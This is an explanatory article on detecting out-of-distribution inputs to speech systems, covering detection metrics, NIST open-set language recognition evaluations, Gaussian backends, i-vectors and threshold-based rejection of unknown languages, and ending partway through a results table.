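# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to speech-enabled AI systems

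## What is an out-of-distribution input to a speech system?

Speech-enabled AI systems take recorded sound as input. A speech recogniser transcribes it, a spoken language identification (LID) system identifies the language, and a keyword spotter detects words from a fixed list. These systems learn from recordings, usually labelled with the right answer, that cover only certain languages, accents, sounds and recording conditions. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is of a kind that the training data did not represent, and in-distribution otherwise.

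Most speech systems return an answer whether or not the input is familiar. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person.

### From sound wave to answer

A microphone turns a spoken word into a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second. Few systems classify these readings directly. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual first step, which is to cut the waveform into overlapping slices of 10 to 30 milliseconds and compute how strong each frequency is in each slice. Together, the slices form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Many systems then regroup the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by spacing low frequencies farther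 apart. The step from 100 to 200 hertz spans about 133 units on this scale, compared with about 20 for the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz.

*On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Bukhsh and Saeed, 2022) describes a small keyword spotter that splits audio into 25-millisecond slices, starting 10 milliseconds apart, and converts each slice into 64 mel values. A clip of just under a second, about 15,700 readings, becomes 98 slices of 64 numbers. A neural network reduces these to an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (1,024 here) that summarises the clip. The network's last layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class, called a logit, so a spotter for 31 keywords produces 31 logits.

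Language identifiers have the same structure. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (Fang, He and Jiang, 2026) describes one that computes an embedding of the utterance and a score for each of 35 languages, then selects the language with the highest score. It identified the correct language for 91% of test utterances. Some newer encoders take the waveform as input instead of a spectrogram, but the systems that use them still compute an embedding and logits.

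To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose a language identifier can identify only English, Spanish and Mandarin, and its input is a clip of Javanese. It produces logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 9.41, gives probabilities of 78.6% for English, 17.5% for Spanish and 3.9% for Mandarin. The system reports English, with what looks like fair confidence. The three probabilities have to add up to 100%, with no share set aside for "none of these".

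Softmax also discards information that might have helped. Subtracting 10 from all three logits does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If all three logits were very low, that could have been a sign that the input fitted none of the classes, but the output would still be English at 78.6%.

In some classifiers, the scores don't have to add up to 100%. *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction* (2026) covers utterances that mix two languages, and one of its classifiers gives each language a separate sigmoid score, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is that language's logit. All the scores can therefore be low at once, but they won't necessarily be low for Javanese. With the logits above, English would still get 88%.

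### Kinds of unfamiliar audio

The clearest example is a language the system was not trained to recognize. In *Modernizing Open-Set Speech Language Identification*, Eyceoz, Lee and Beigi (2022) trained language identification (LID) systems on French, Turkish, Spanish, Korean, Mandarin, English and Russian, then tested them on those languages plus Javanese and Bengali. LID researchers call the first seven target languages and the other two out-of-set languages. Eyceoz et al. noted that almost all leading LID systems at the time were closed-set, meaning they assigned every input to a known language and so always misclassified out-of-set languages. Open-set systems can also label an input as none of the known languages.

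An input can be in a familiar language but spoken with an unfamiliar accent or in an unfamiliar regional dialect. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on accented English from people whose first language was one of six others. An input can also contain a single new word. Barreiros, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting* that recognisers do worse on words that were rare in their training data, especially specialised terms. Keyword spotters that accept any word a user types in have a similar weakness. According to *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (2025), they generally perform much better on words from their training vocabulary than on words outside it.

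Silence and non-speech sounds, such as coughing, rain or a slammed door, can also be out of distribution. Some recognisers transcribe silence as words. Ordinary speech can be out of distribution too if it arrives through an unfamiliar microphone, over a poor line or against background noise.

### New classes and new conditions

These cases differ in what has changed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey drawn mostly from image recognition, distinguishes two kinds of change. In a semantic shift, the distribution of correct labels changes because inputs come from classes that training never included, such as Javanese for the three-language identifier. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the set of labels stays the same, as when English is recorded through a bad microphone.

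Whether a recording is a new condition or a new class can depend on what the system identifies. For example, an unfamiliar dialect is a new condition for a system that identifies languages but a new class for one that identifies dialects.

The system has no right answer to give for a new class, so rejecting the input loses nothing, but it often still gives the right answer for a known class in new conditions. In *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification*, Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) tested mms-lid-126, which identifies 126 languages. Its accuracy was 96.4% on clean recordings from FLEURS, a multilingual speech collection, 79.1% with background chatter mixed in, and 71.4% after LPC10, a codec that compresses speech very heavily. A detector that rejected all the LPC10 audio would discard about seven right answers for every three wrong ones. A missing language such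 as Javanese can be identified only if it is added to the labels, whereas training can recover much of the accuracy lost to new conditions. A version of the model that the team fine-tuned on LPC10 speech reached 92.2% on it.

A speech system should usually reject new classes and cope with new conditions, but there are exceptions. Yang and colleagues describe OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and the words "does not want to" allow for rejecting inputs out of caution. They suggest that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, a system may do well to reject any input that departs from its training data, even if it belongs to a known class.

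Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, trained detectors of voice disorders on speech from a headset microphone, then simulated how the test recordings would have sounded through 20 smartphones. They scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on healthy voices and its accuracy on disordered voices. One detector's score fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points across the phones, and by 12.5 points on the worst phone, from 84.0% to 71.5%. A clinic might reasonably refuse recordings from that phone, but retraining the detector to give similar embeddings for the same speech through different microphones recovered about seven points on it, even though that phone was not in the training set.

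Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) inconsistently because of the two shifts. Derrida and colleagues apply the term to noise and codecs, and call a system's ability to cope with them OOD generalisation. Most work on detection uses the term more narrowly. *OpenOOD v1.5*, an image benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class and the classifier should recognise it. A detection result can therefore depend heavily on how researchers label familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions.

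OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the familiar ones. In the first version of that benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data show only a semantic shift, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. For its largest image collection, the later version sorted the data sets by how well existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning, so "near" there means little more than "difficult".

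Bukhsh and Saeed tested an out-of-distribution detector for audio with a keyword spotter. The detector compares a clip's embedding with the nearest embeddings from the training data, and they set it to accept 95% of clips of the English keywords that the spotter knew. It wrongly accepted 4.7% of coughs, sneezes and similar sounds and 2.7% of clips from a multilingual speech collection, but 39.4% of Spanish keywords and 52.3% of spoken commands from another English data set. Bukhsh and Saeed observe that the keyword clips generally last one second, and that detection gets harder when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data sets have similar characteristics. How near a clip was to the training data therefore seems to have depended as much on its format as on its language.

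### Scores, thresholds and errors

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its probability density under the training distribution falls below some small value. In practice, nobody knows the density for real speech, so detectors instead compute a detection score, a number for how familiar an input looks. The score need not be a true probability as long as it ranks inputs in roughly the right order. The detector accepts an input if its score is at or above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

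The highest softmax probability can serve as such a score. In the table, also invented, the identifier for English, Spanish and Mandarin has processed ten clips, including the Javanese one. Clips in a known language count as in-distribution even in bad conditions.

| Clip | Status | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| English, quiet room | in-distribution | 0.97 |
| Spanish, quiet room | in-distribution | 0.93 |
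| Mandarin, quiet room | in-distribution | 0.88 |
| Javanese | OOD | 0.79 |
| English, street noise | in-distribution | 0.74 |
| Bengali | OOD | 0.66 |
| Turkish | OOD | 0.58 |
| Spanish, heavy compression | in-distribution | 0.52 |
| Coughing | OOD | 0.45 |
| Rain | OOD | 0.38 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the detector rejects the compressed Spanish, which is a false rejection (an in-distribution input flagged as OOD). It also accepts the Javanese, which is a missed detection (an OOD input accepted as in-distribution). Each error affects one clip in five, or 20%. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent, so for this table it is 20%.

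Raising the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more valid ones. At 0.80, the detector catches every OOD clip but also rejects the noisy English, and false rejections rise to 40%. Eyceoz and colleagues found the same tradeoff with real speech. With a threshold of 0.7 on the highest softmax probability, one of their language identifiers correctly identified 80.8% of target-language clips and rejected 76.6% of the Javanese and Bengali clips. At 0.9, it rejected 97.7% of the clips in unknown languages but correctly identified only 35.4% of target-language clips.

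Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. One such measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. A useless detector gets 50%. The table has five in-distribution clips and five OOD clips, which make 25 pairs. The noisy English scores as less familiar than the Javanese, and the compressed Spanish scores as less familiar than the Javanese, the Bengali and the Turkish. The in-distribution clip scores as more familiar in the other 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%.

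FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution clips, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.52. It then also accepts the Javanese, Bengali and Turkish clips, which makes the FPR95 60%. A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. Bukhsh and Saeed's detector had an AUROC of 93.1% on the Spanish keywords but accepted 39.4% of them.

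If the two clips recorded in bad conditions are removed, every remaining in-distribution clip outscores every OOD clip, so the AUROC rises to 100% and the FPR95 falls to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed. The effect also occurs outside this small example. In experiments on images, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors did much worse when the test included known classes in new conditions, because they relied on surface differences.

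The EER is also used for tasks other than OOD detection, and an EER means little unless the task is known. Fang and colleagues report an EER of about 17% for 40 languages absent from their network's training data, but the task was to judge whether two recordings were in the same language, based on the similarity of their embeddings. Formal evaluations of language recognition mostly use an average cost of the two types of error instead.

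Papers disagree about which class is "positive" in FPR95. Bukhsh and Saeed treat in-distribution inputs as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, and so does *OpenOOD v1.5*. Under this second convention, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the full table, catching all five OOD clips takes a threshold just above 0.79, which also rejects the noisy English and the compressed Spanish. FPR95 is then 40%, compared with 60% under the first convention. AUROC and EER are the same under both. From here on, in-distribution inputs are the positive class, so FPR95 measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts.

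## How did spoken language identification learn to reject unknown languages?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised public evaluations of spoken language recognition since 1996. It sends every team the same recordings, collects their systems' answers and scores them. Some of these tests included languages that NIST had not announced, and a good system had to reject them. The gain from doing so depended on the scoring and was small in 2009.

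### The 2009 evaluation and its average cost

NIST's 2009 evaluation plan divided the task into yes-or-no questions called trials. In each trial, the system decided whether a recording contained speech in one target language. *Multilevel and Session Variability Compensated Language Recognition* (Gonzalez-Dominguez, Lopez-Moreno and colleagues, 2010) reports that the final test had 23 target languages, so each recording led to 23 trials. The system had no separate answer for "unknown language", so to reject a recording it had to answer "no" in all 23 trials.

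Every team had to enter the closed-set condition, in which each recording was in one of the target languages. In the optional open-set condition, some recordings were in other languages, which NIST did not disclose. Another optional condition compared languages two at a time, and NIST was especially interested in closely related pairs such as Hindi and Urdu. The recordings contained roughly 3, 10 or 30 seconds of speech, and NIST scored each length separately. All the audio was telephone quality, though much of it came from Voice of America radio broadcasts.

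The main measure was an average cost, C_avg:

C_avg = (1/N) Σ_T [ C_miss · P_target · P_miss(T) + Σ_L C_fa · P_non-target · P_fa(T, L) + C_fa · P_out-of-set · P_fa(T, O) ]

The outer sum runs over the target languages T, and the inner sum runs over all the other target languages L.

| Term | Meaning | Value in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of target languages | 23 |
| P_miss(T) | share of recordings in T that get a "no" for T | measured |
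| P_fa(T, L) | share of recordings in L that get a "yes" for T | measured |
| P_fa(T, O) | share of out-of-set recordings that get a "yes" for T | measured |
| C_miss, C_fa | cost of a wrong "no" and of a wrong "yes" | 1 each |
| P_target | assumed probability that the recording is in T | 0.5 |
| P_out-of-set | assumed probability that its language is out-of-set | 0 (closed-set) or 0.2 (open-set) |
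| P_non-target | assumed probability of each other target language | 0.5/22 (closed-set) or 0.3/22 (open-set) |

NIST defines errors relative to the target language. A "miss" is rejecting speech in that language, and a "false alarm" is accepting speech in another. Accepting an unknown language is therefore a false alarm in NIST's terms but a missed detection in OOD detection.

Suppose a system misses 10% of recordings in each target language, and each of its 23 detectors wrongly accepts 2% of recordings in every other target language and 5% of out-of-set recordings. Its closed-set cost is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. Its open-set cost is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 6.6%. A system that always answers "no" or always answers "yes" has a cost of 50%.

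Open-set C_avg only lightly penalizes a system for failing to reject unknown languages. Suppose a system handles every target-language recording perfectly but always mistakes an unknown language for exactly one of the 23 targets. Each unknown-language recording then produces one wrong "yes" and 22 correct "no" answers, so the average false-alarm rate on out-of-set speech is 1/23, or 4.3%. That rate is weighted by 0.2, so it adds less than one percentage point to C_avg, even though the system never rejects a recording as unknown. Gonzalez-Dominguez and colleagues submitted the same scores to the closed-set and open-set conditions, with no adjustment for unknown languages, and came second in the 30-second open-set condition.

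NIST could have used the EER instead, but the EER applies one threshold to a pool of scores. Brümmer, Burget and colleagues, in *BUT-AGNITIO System Description for NIST Language Recognition Evaluation 2009*, argue that pooling scores from different target languages is misleading. If a system overestimates the likelihood of Spanish, its probability for Spanish is too high and its probabilities for all other languages are too low, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The best threshold then moves up for Spanish and down for the other languages. C_avg avoids this problem because it averages error rates after the system has made its decisions.

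### A wide Gaussian for all other languages

Brümmer and colleagues, from Brno University of Technology and the company Agnitio, gave their open-set system an explicit class for unknown languages. In the first of the system's three stages, several recognisers each convert a recording into a list of 23 to 68 scores. Some use the spectrum of the sound. Others run a phoneme recogniser built for Hungarian, Russian or English on the speech, whatever its language, and use the resulting sequences of speech sounds.

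The second stage, the backend, converts these lists into log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of how probable the list would be if the recording were in a given language. To compute it, the backend uses a Gaussian model, which treats the score lists of one language as a cloud of points, densest at the centre and thinning out in a bell shape. For language k with centre μₖ, the log-likelihood of a list x is

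log p(x | k) = −½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − μₖ) + constant

W is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how much the scores vary between recordings in the same language and which scores vary together. All 23 target languages share one W, so their score distributions have the same shape and differ only in where they are centred.

Sharing W makes the comparison between languages linear, because the term xᵀW⁻¹x is the same for every language and cancels, as *Language-depedent I-Vectors for LRE15* (2017) notes. This keeps the backend simple, but it makes the system overconfident about strange inputs. In an invented example with a single score, W = 1, and two target languages centred at 3 and −3, a recording that scores 10 lies seven standard deviations from the nearer centre and resembles neither language. Its log-likelihood is −24.5 under the nearer language and −84.5 under the other,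 leaving out the constant they share. The difference of 60 means odds of about 10²⁶ to 1 for the nearer language, so a closed-set system would accept the recording with almost complete certainty.

In the open-set version, Brümmer and colleagues added a 24th class for "some other language". They set its centre to the average of the centres of the 57 languages in their development data (recordings set aside for tuning the system), which included the 23 targets. Its covariance was W + B, where B, the between-class covariance, measures how widely the 57 centres are scattered.

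*BGOSLR Backend* (2008), a short proposal from the previous December, explains why W and B are added. It starts from the observation that an out-of-set language, unlike a target language, has no training data. The unknown language must still have a centre, and B, the scatter of other languages' centres, indicates where it might be. Recordings in that language would vary around its centre by W, as in any other language. The two kinds of variation are independent, so they add up.

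The proposal applies this rule to every language, and a language's cloud narrows as its training data grows. With W = 1 and B = 9, the variance is 10 for a language with no recordings, 1.9 with one recording, and about 1.01 with a hundred. The system submitted to NIST simplified this by treating the centres of the 23 target languages as exactly known and using the full variance, W + B, for everything else.

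In the example with one score, the class for other languages has its centre at 0 and a variance of 10. The recording that scored 10 now has a log-likelihood of −6.2 under this class, far above the −24.5 of the nearest target, so the system rejects it. The language centred at 3 has the highest likelihood only for scores between about 1.4 and 5.2. Because the covariances differ, the squared term no longer cancels, and each target language gets a limited territory instead of everything on its side of a line. (A general OOD detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance, makes nearly the same comparison.)

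How well this works depends on B, which Brümmer and colleagues estimated from only 57 points, the centres of the 57 languages. These centres can scatter in at most 56 independent directions, but one of the recognisers produced 68 scores. In the remaining directions, the class for other languages is no wider than the target classes, so a recording that is unusual only in those directions does not look any more like an unknown language.

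In the third stage, the system combines the 24 likelihoods with NIST's assumed probabilities and chooses the answer with the lower expected cost. In an open-set trial for Spanish, NIST assigns a probability of 0.5 to Spanish and 0.2 to the class for other languages. If none of the other target languages is plausible, the system answers "yes" unless the recording is more than 2.5 times as likely under the class for other languages as under Spanish. The same model would reject more recordings if NIST had assumed that unknown languages were more common.

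*Data selection and calibration issues in automatic language recognition* (Jančík, Plchot and colleagues, 2010) reports the system's results only for the closed-set condition. The system did worse on shorter recordings, with a C_avg of 2.29% at 30 seconds, 3.77% at 10 seconds and 10.29% at 3 seconds. These figures don't show how well the 24th class worked.

The cost for 30-second recordings had been only 0.77% on the team's own development data. Looking for the reason, Jančík and colleagues found that many speakers appeared in both the training and development sets, and that one language was labelled both Persian and Farsi. After they merged the two labels and removed the overlapping speakers, which discarded over 90% of the development data for Bosnian and Ukrainian, the cost on NIST's 30-second recordings fell to 1.93%. Speaker overlap could also mislead a team setting a rejection rule,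 because familiar speakers make target languages look easier to recognise than they are.

### Choosing which other languages to train on

The Brno–Agnitio backend drew on 34 languages besides the targets. Few teams can collect that much extra speech, so BenZeghiba, Gauvain and Lamel (2009), in *Gaussian Backend design for open-set language detection*, proposed a backend that uses data from the target languages only. For 30-second recordings, its C_avg was 4.5% on NIST's 2005 evaluation data and 3.4% on the 2007 data, which they considered comparable with other published results. Those evaluations had 7 and 14 target languages, so the figures can't be compared directly with results from 2009.

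In *Training Candidate Selection for Effective Rejection in Open-Set Language Identification*, Zhang and Hansen studied the case where a team can train on only a few out-of-set languages. Their five target languages, Dari, Farsi, Hindi, Pashto and Urdu, are closely related. Another 35 languages were out-of-set, and the system could train on only five of them. It used one model for each target language and a single model for all out-of-set languages.

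They compared languages in three ways. They grouped them in a family tree by origin and geography, and counted how often pitch rose, fell or stayed level in each. They also ran recordings through the language identifier and measured how closely each out-of-set language's average scores resembled those of the targets. The rankings differed greatly. By the identifier's scores, Spanish was closest to the targets, while Bengali, which belongs to the same branch of the family tree as the targets, was 19th and Georgian, the closest in pitch, was 21st. Linguistic measures of similarity are therefore an unreliable guide to which languages a system will confuse.

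Zhang and Hansen argued that a good set should contain some languages that are easily confused with the targets, to sharpen the boundary around them, and a distant one, to represent the rest of the world's languages. It should also avoid near-duplicates. They settled on Spanish, Haitian Creole, Ukrainian and Amharic, which are close to the targets, and Mandarin, which ranked last both by pitch and by the identifier's scores. The table gives results with the better of their two classifiers.

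| Out-of-set languages in training | Out-of-set recordings accepted | Target recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 18.4% | 11.5% |
| Five chosen at random | 36.8% | 16.0% |
| Five close to the targets | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Five far from the targets | 29.2% | 14.6% |
| Four close and one far | 24.8% | 15.3% |

The five chosen languages closed about two-thirds of the gap in missed detections between five random languages and all 35, and the false rejection rate hardly changed. C_avg fell less, from 16.1% with the random five to 14.9% with the chosen five.

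The benefit may be smaller in practice. Zhang and Hansen tried only one random set, which may have been unlucky. They also used recordings of all 35 languages to rank them, which a team facing truly unknown languages could not do. The test included the five training languages, so the error rate on the other 30 was probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

They also found that a class for unknown languages can work well on the languages used to build it but much worse on others. When they trained on the five random languages and tested on only those five, the system wrongly accepted 15.8% of out-of-set recordings. When they tested on all 35, it wrongly accepted 36.8%.

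### I-vectors

Zhang and Hansen's system summarised each recording as an i-vector, a kind of embedding that had become standard in language recognition and can be computed without a neural network. The system first described each short slice of speech with 56 numbers. It then fitted 1,024 Gaussians to slices from all the training data to build a general model of speech sounds, called a universal background model.

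A particular recording never fits this map exactly. Someone speaking Hindi over a poor telephone line produces a different mix of sounds, and the centres of the 1,024 Gaussians would have to move to match it. With 56 numbers for each centre, that makes 57,344 numbers, far too many to estimate from half a minute of speech. The i-vector model assumes that the centres move together in a limited number of ways:

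M = m + Tw

Here m holds the centres of the general map, M holds the centres after they have been moved to fit the recording, and T is a matrix, learned from training data, that describes 400 common patterns of movement. The i-vector is the best estimate of w, a list of 400 numbers that measure how much of each pattern the recording shows. The speaker's voice and the telephone line affect the i-vector as well as the language, so the system needs a classifier to pick out the part that depends on language.

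A short recording gives a less certain estimate of w, but the i-vector is a single best guess and doesn't include that uncertainty. *Language-depedent I-Vectors for LRE15* proposes a way to pass that uncertainty to the backend. Other researchers simply gave the classifier the recording's length as an extra input.

McCree's *Multiclass Discriminative Training of i-vector Language Recognition* applied the extra Gaussian class to i-vectors. It modelled each language's i-vectors with a Gaussian, tuned these models to separate the languages, and trained one more Gaussian so that the system could handle unknown languages.

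### The 2015 challenge

In 2015, NIST held a separate competition that made unknown languages much more important. It distributed i-vectors instead of audio, which let machine learning researchers with no experience of speech processing take part. In the task, described in NIST's *The 2015 Language Recognition i-Vector Machine Learning Challenge* (2015), a system had to label each test recording as one of 50 target languages or as "out-of-set".

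Teams received 300 labelled i-vectors for each target language, 15,000 in total, and none labelled as out-of-set. They also received 6,431 unlabelled i-vectors from a mix of target and unknown languages. NIST did not say how many languages were unknown or which i-vectors belonged to them. Greenberg, Tong and colleagues (2016) later reported, in *Summary of the 2015 NIST Language Recognition i-Vector Machine Learning Challenge*, that the unlabelled set and the test set each covered 65 languages, 50 target and 15 out-of-set. The test set had 100 recordings for each language, so 1,500 of its 6,500 recordings were out-of-set.

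The organisers chose only languages for which they had recordings from more than one source. Otherwise a system might have appeared to recognise a language when it had only learned to recognise a particular radio station or telephone collection. They also preferred languages that are easily confused with each other.

NIST's first plan was to score systems by the percentage of correct answers, but the challenge used a cost:

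Cost = (1 − P_oos)/n · Σₖ P_error(k) + P_oos · P_error(oos)

The sum runs over the n = 50 target languages. P_error(k) is the error rate on target language k, and P_error(oos) is the error rate on out-of-set recordings. P_oos, the assumed probability of an out-of-set language, is 0.23.

In the NIST 2015 language recognition challenge, a mistake on an out-of-set recording counted almost exactly as much as a mistake on a target-language recording. The out-of-set class had about 15 times the weight of any single target language, but it also had 15 times as many recordings, as the figures from Greenberg and colleagues show. The score was therefore practically the overall error rate, and a score of 22.67 means that a system got about 22.7% of the recordings wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, who describe the University of Texas at Dallas entry in *UTD-CRSS System for the NIST 2015 Language Recognition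 I-Vector Machine Learning Challenge*, believed that an out-of-set mistake counted more than ten times as much as a target-language one.

A system that never answered "out-of-set" lost 23 points even if it made no other mistakes, whereas under the 2009 scoring, a system with a similar failure could lose less than one point.

NIST supplied a simple baseline that averages the training i-vectors of each language and assigns each test recording to the language whose average points in the most similar direction. The baseline has no step for rejecting a recording. Yu and colleagues report a baseline score of 39.59, of which 23 points come from the out-of-set recordings. The remaining 16.59 points correspond to an average error rate of about 21.5% on the target languages.

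### Direct and indirect detection

Yu and colleagues compared two ways to detect unknown languages. Both start with a classifier trained on the 50 target languages. The direct strategy labels a test recording "out-of-set" if the classifier's highest probability for it falls below a threshold. Eyceoz and colleagues later put a threshold on the highest probability too.

The indirect strategy uses a similar threshold on the unlabelled data, to find examples of unknown languages from which a new classifier can learn:

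1. Adjust all i-vectors to a common length and scale.
2. Train a classifier on the 50 target languages.
3. Run it on the unlabelled i-vectors and set aside those for which its highest probability is below 0.4.
4. Sort these presumed unknowns into K clusters of similar i-vectors.
5. Train a new classifier with 50 + K classes, and treat a test recording assigned to any of the K clusters as out-of-set.

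Yu and colleagues chose 0.4 by looking at the probabilities the classifier gave to right and wrong languages on a held-out 30% of the labelled data. They used clusters in step 4 because the presumed unknowns, when plotted, covered a larger area than any target language. Brümmer and colleagues had handled a similar spread with one wide Gaussian, whereas this method used several smaller classes.

They tried the strategies with two classifiers, a neural network with two hidden layers and LDA-SVM. LDA-SVM uses linear discriminant analysis to reduce the i-vector's 400 numbers to the 49 combinations that best separate the 50 languages, then draws curved boundaries between the languages with a support vector machine. Lower scores are better.

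| System | Score |
|---|---|
| NIST baseline, never rejects | 39.59 |
| Neural network, never rejects | 37.38 |
| LDA-SVM, never rejects | 35.32 |
| Neural network, direct | 32.71 |
| LDA-SVM, direct | 28.51 |
| Neural network, indirect | 26.56 |
| LDA-SVM, indirect | 22.67 |
| Vote of four indirect systems | 21.84 |

Rejecting every unknown language without rejecting any target language would have lowered the LDA-SVM classifier's score by 23 points, from 35.32 to 12.32. The direct strategy lowered it by about 7 points and the indirect strategy by nearly 13.

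Only part of the indirect strategy's lead came from learning about unknown languages. Without clustering or other refinements, the indirect LDA-SVM system scored 25.64, which was 2.87 points lower, and so better, than the direct one. Adding the length of the recording as an input lowered the score to 24.72, clustering lowered it to 23.49, and giving the out-of-set classes extra weight in training lowered it to 22.67. Yu and colleagues added the extra weight because they thought out-of-set mistakes were penalized so heavily. Another likely reason it helped is that unknown languages made up 23% of the test but a much smaller share of the training data.

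The basic indirect system probably did better because low confidence is ambiguous. A classifier may give a low confidence score because it was not trained on the language, or because the recording is short, noisy or in a target language that resembles another. It may also give a high score to an unknown language that resembles one of the 50 targets. No confidence threshold can handle all of these cases correctly.

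Retraining can correct some of these mistakes. If the unlabelled data contain 100 recordings in one unknown language and 60 of them (an invented figure) fall below the threshold, the new classifier learns from those 60 roughly where the language lies. It can then reject test recordings in that language even if the first classifier would have been confident about them. Yu and colleagues also repeated the linear discriminant analysis with the out-of-set examples included. The original 49 combinations best separated the targets from each other, but they may have left out differences that separate them from other languages.

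This worked even though the examples of unknown languages were unreliable. The unlabelled set held about 5,000 target-language recordings and 1,500 out-of-set ones, according to figures from Greenberg and colleagues. If the classifier was unsure about 10% of the target-language recordings, about 500 of them would have been among the presumed unknowns. Yu and colleagues noticed that many of the presumed unknowns overlapped with target languages in their plot and suspected these were false detections.

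The unlabelled data may have given the indirect strategy an advantage that a deployed system would lack. The unlabelled set and the test set drew on a similar mix of sources, and both contained 15 out-of-set languages, apparently the same 15. If so, the retrained classifier was mostly recognising languages that had already appeared, unlabelled, in its training data. Zhang and Hansen's jump from 15.8% to 36.8% suggests that the results would have been noticeably worse on unknown languages absent from the unlabelled set. A company that deploys a language identifier could copy the strategy by collecting unlabelled recordings from its own users. That would help with the unknown languages its users often speak, but less with those that rarely come up.

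Yu and colleagues' scores come from the 30% of the test set that NIST used for its public leaderboard, about 1,950 recordings. The gap between the direct and indirect LDA-SVM systems is more than 100 recordings, but the vote of four systems beat the best single one by only about 16. Teams could submit up to 100 entries a day and see their leaderboard scores, so they could tune their systems to those recordings. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, at least for the top teams. Sun, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *I2R Submission to the 2015 NIST Language Recognition I-vector Challenge*, report that their entry beat the baseline by 55.0% on the leaderboard recordings and by 54.5% on the rest.

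Sun and colleagues, who were among the leaders, also searched the unlabelled data for unknown languages. They selected the i-vectors that looked most like out-of-set speech and then cleaned up the resulting clusters, which addresses the contamination that Yu and colleagues had noticed. In *Out-of-Set i-Vector Selection for Open-set Language Identification*, Behravan, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2016) instead selected out-of-set i-vectors with a statistical outlier test.

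Greenberg and colleagues reported that 46 of the challenge's 56 participants beat the baseline. Six also beat an "oracle" system that had access to the hidden labels of the unlabelled data. This shows that a team could do very well without those labels, but it doesn't prove the labels were worthless, because the oracle used a different kind of classifier from many of the entries. The error rate on out-of-set recordings was in the middle of the range of error rates for individual languages. The leading systems did well on Burmese and had more trouble with Hindi and, to the organisers' surprise, English, which the systems had been trained to identify.

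### The open-set test in later evaluations

By then, NIST's main series of evaluations had moved on to a different problem, distinguishing between pairs of languages. In the 2011 evaluation, systems tested each recording against pairs of target languages (NIST, 2011). The new measure concentrated on the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, such as Hindi and Urdu or Lao and Thai (Greenberg, Martin and Przybocki, 2012, *The 2011 NIST language recognition evaluation*).

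NIST's main 2015 evaluation, which was separate from the i-vector challenge, grouped 20 target languages into clusters of related languages. Under its rules, the only wrong languages that counted in a trial were others from the same cluster (NIST, 2015), so unknown languages were not tested. NIST's *LRE17 evaluation plan* also grouped its 14 target languages into five clusters, and the 2022 evaluation required one score for each of 14 target languages. Neither appears to have restored the open-set condition. After 2009, a team could apparently do well in NIST's main series with a system that could not reject an unknown language.

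## Can neural language identifiers handle languages they were never trained on?

Neural networks have largely replaced i-vectors in language identification, but standard neural identifiers can still only choose among the languages they were trained on. To handle other languages, developers can reject recordings that the identifier is unsure about, compare a recording with samples of the new language, or train on so many languages that few remain unknown.

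### Rejecting uncertain answers

The simplest method is to put a threshold on the highest softmax probability, as Yu and colleagues did in NIST's 2015 challenge. Eyceoz and colleagues tried this in 2022 with two networks. The better network was a time-delay neural network (TDNN), in which each layer combines neighbouring slices of sound, so later layers cover longer stretches of speech. They trained it on about eight hours of speech in each of seven target languages. Without a threshold, it identified 95% of target-language clips correctly.

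| Threshold | Target-language clips correctly identified | Unknown-language clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.7 | 91.4% | 59.3% |
| 0.8 | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.825 | 78.7% | 86.0% |

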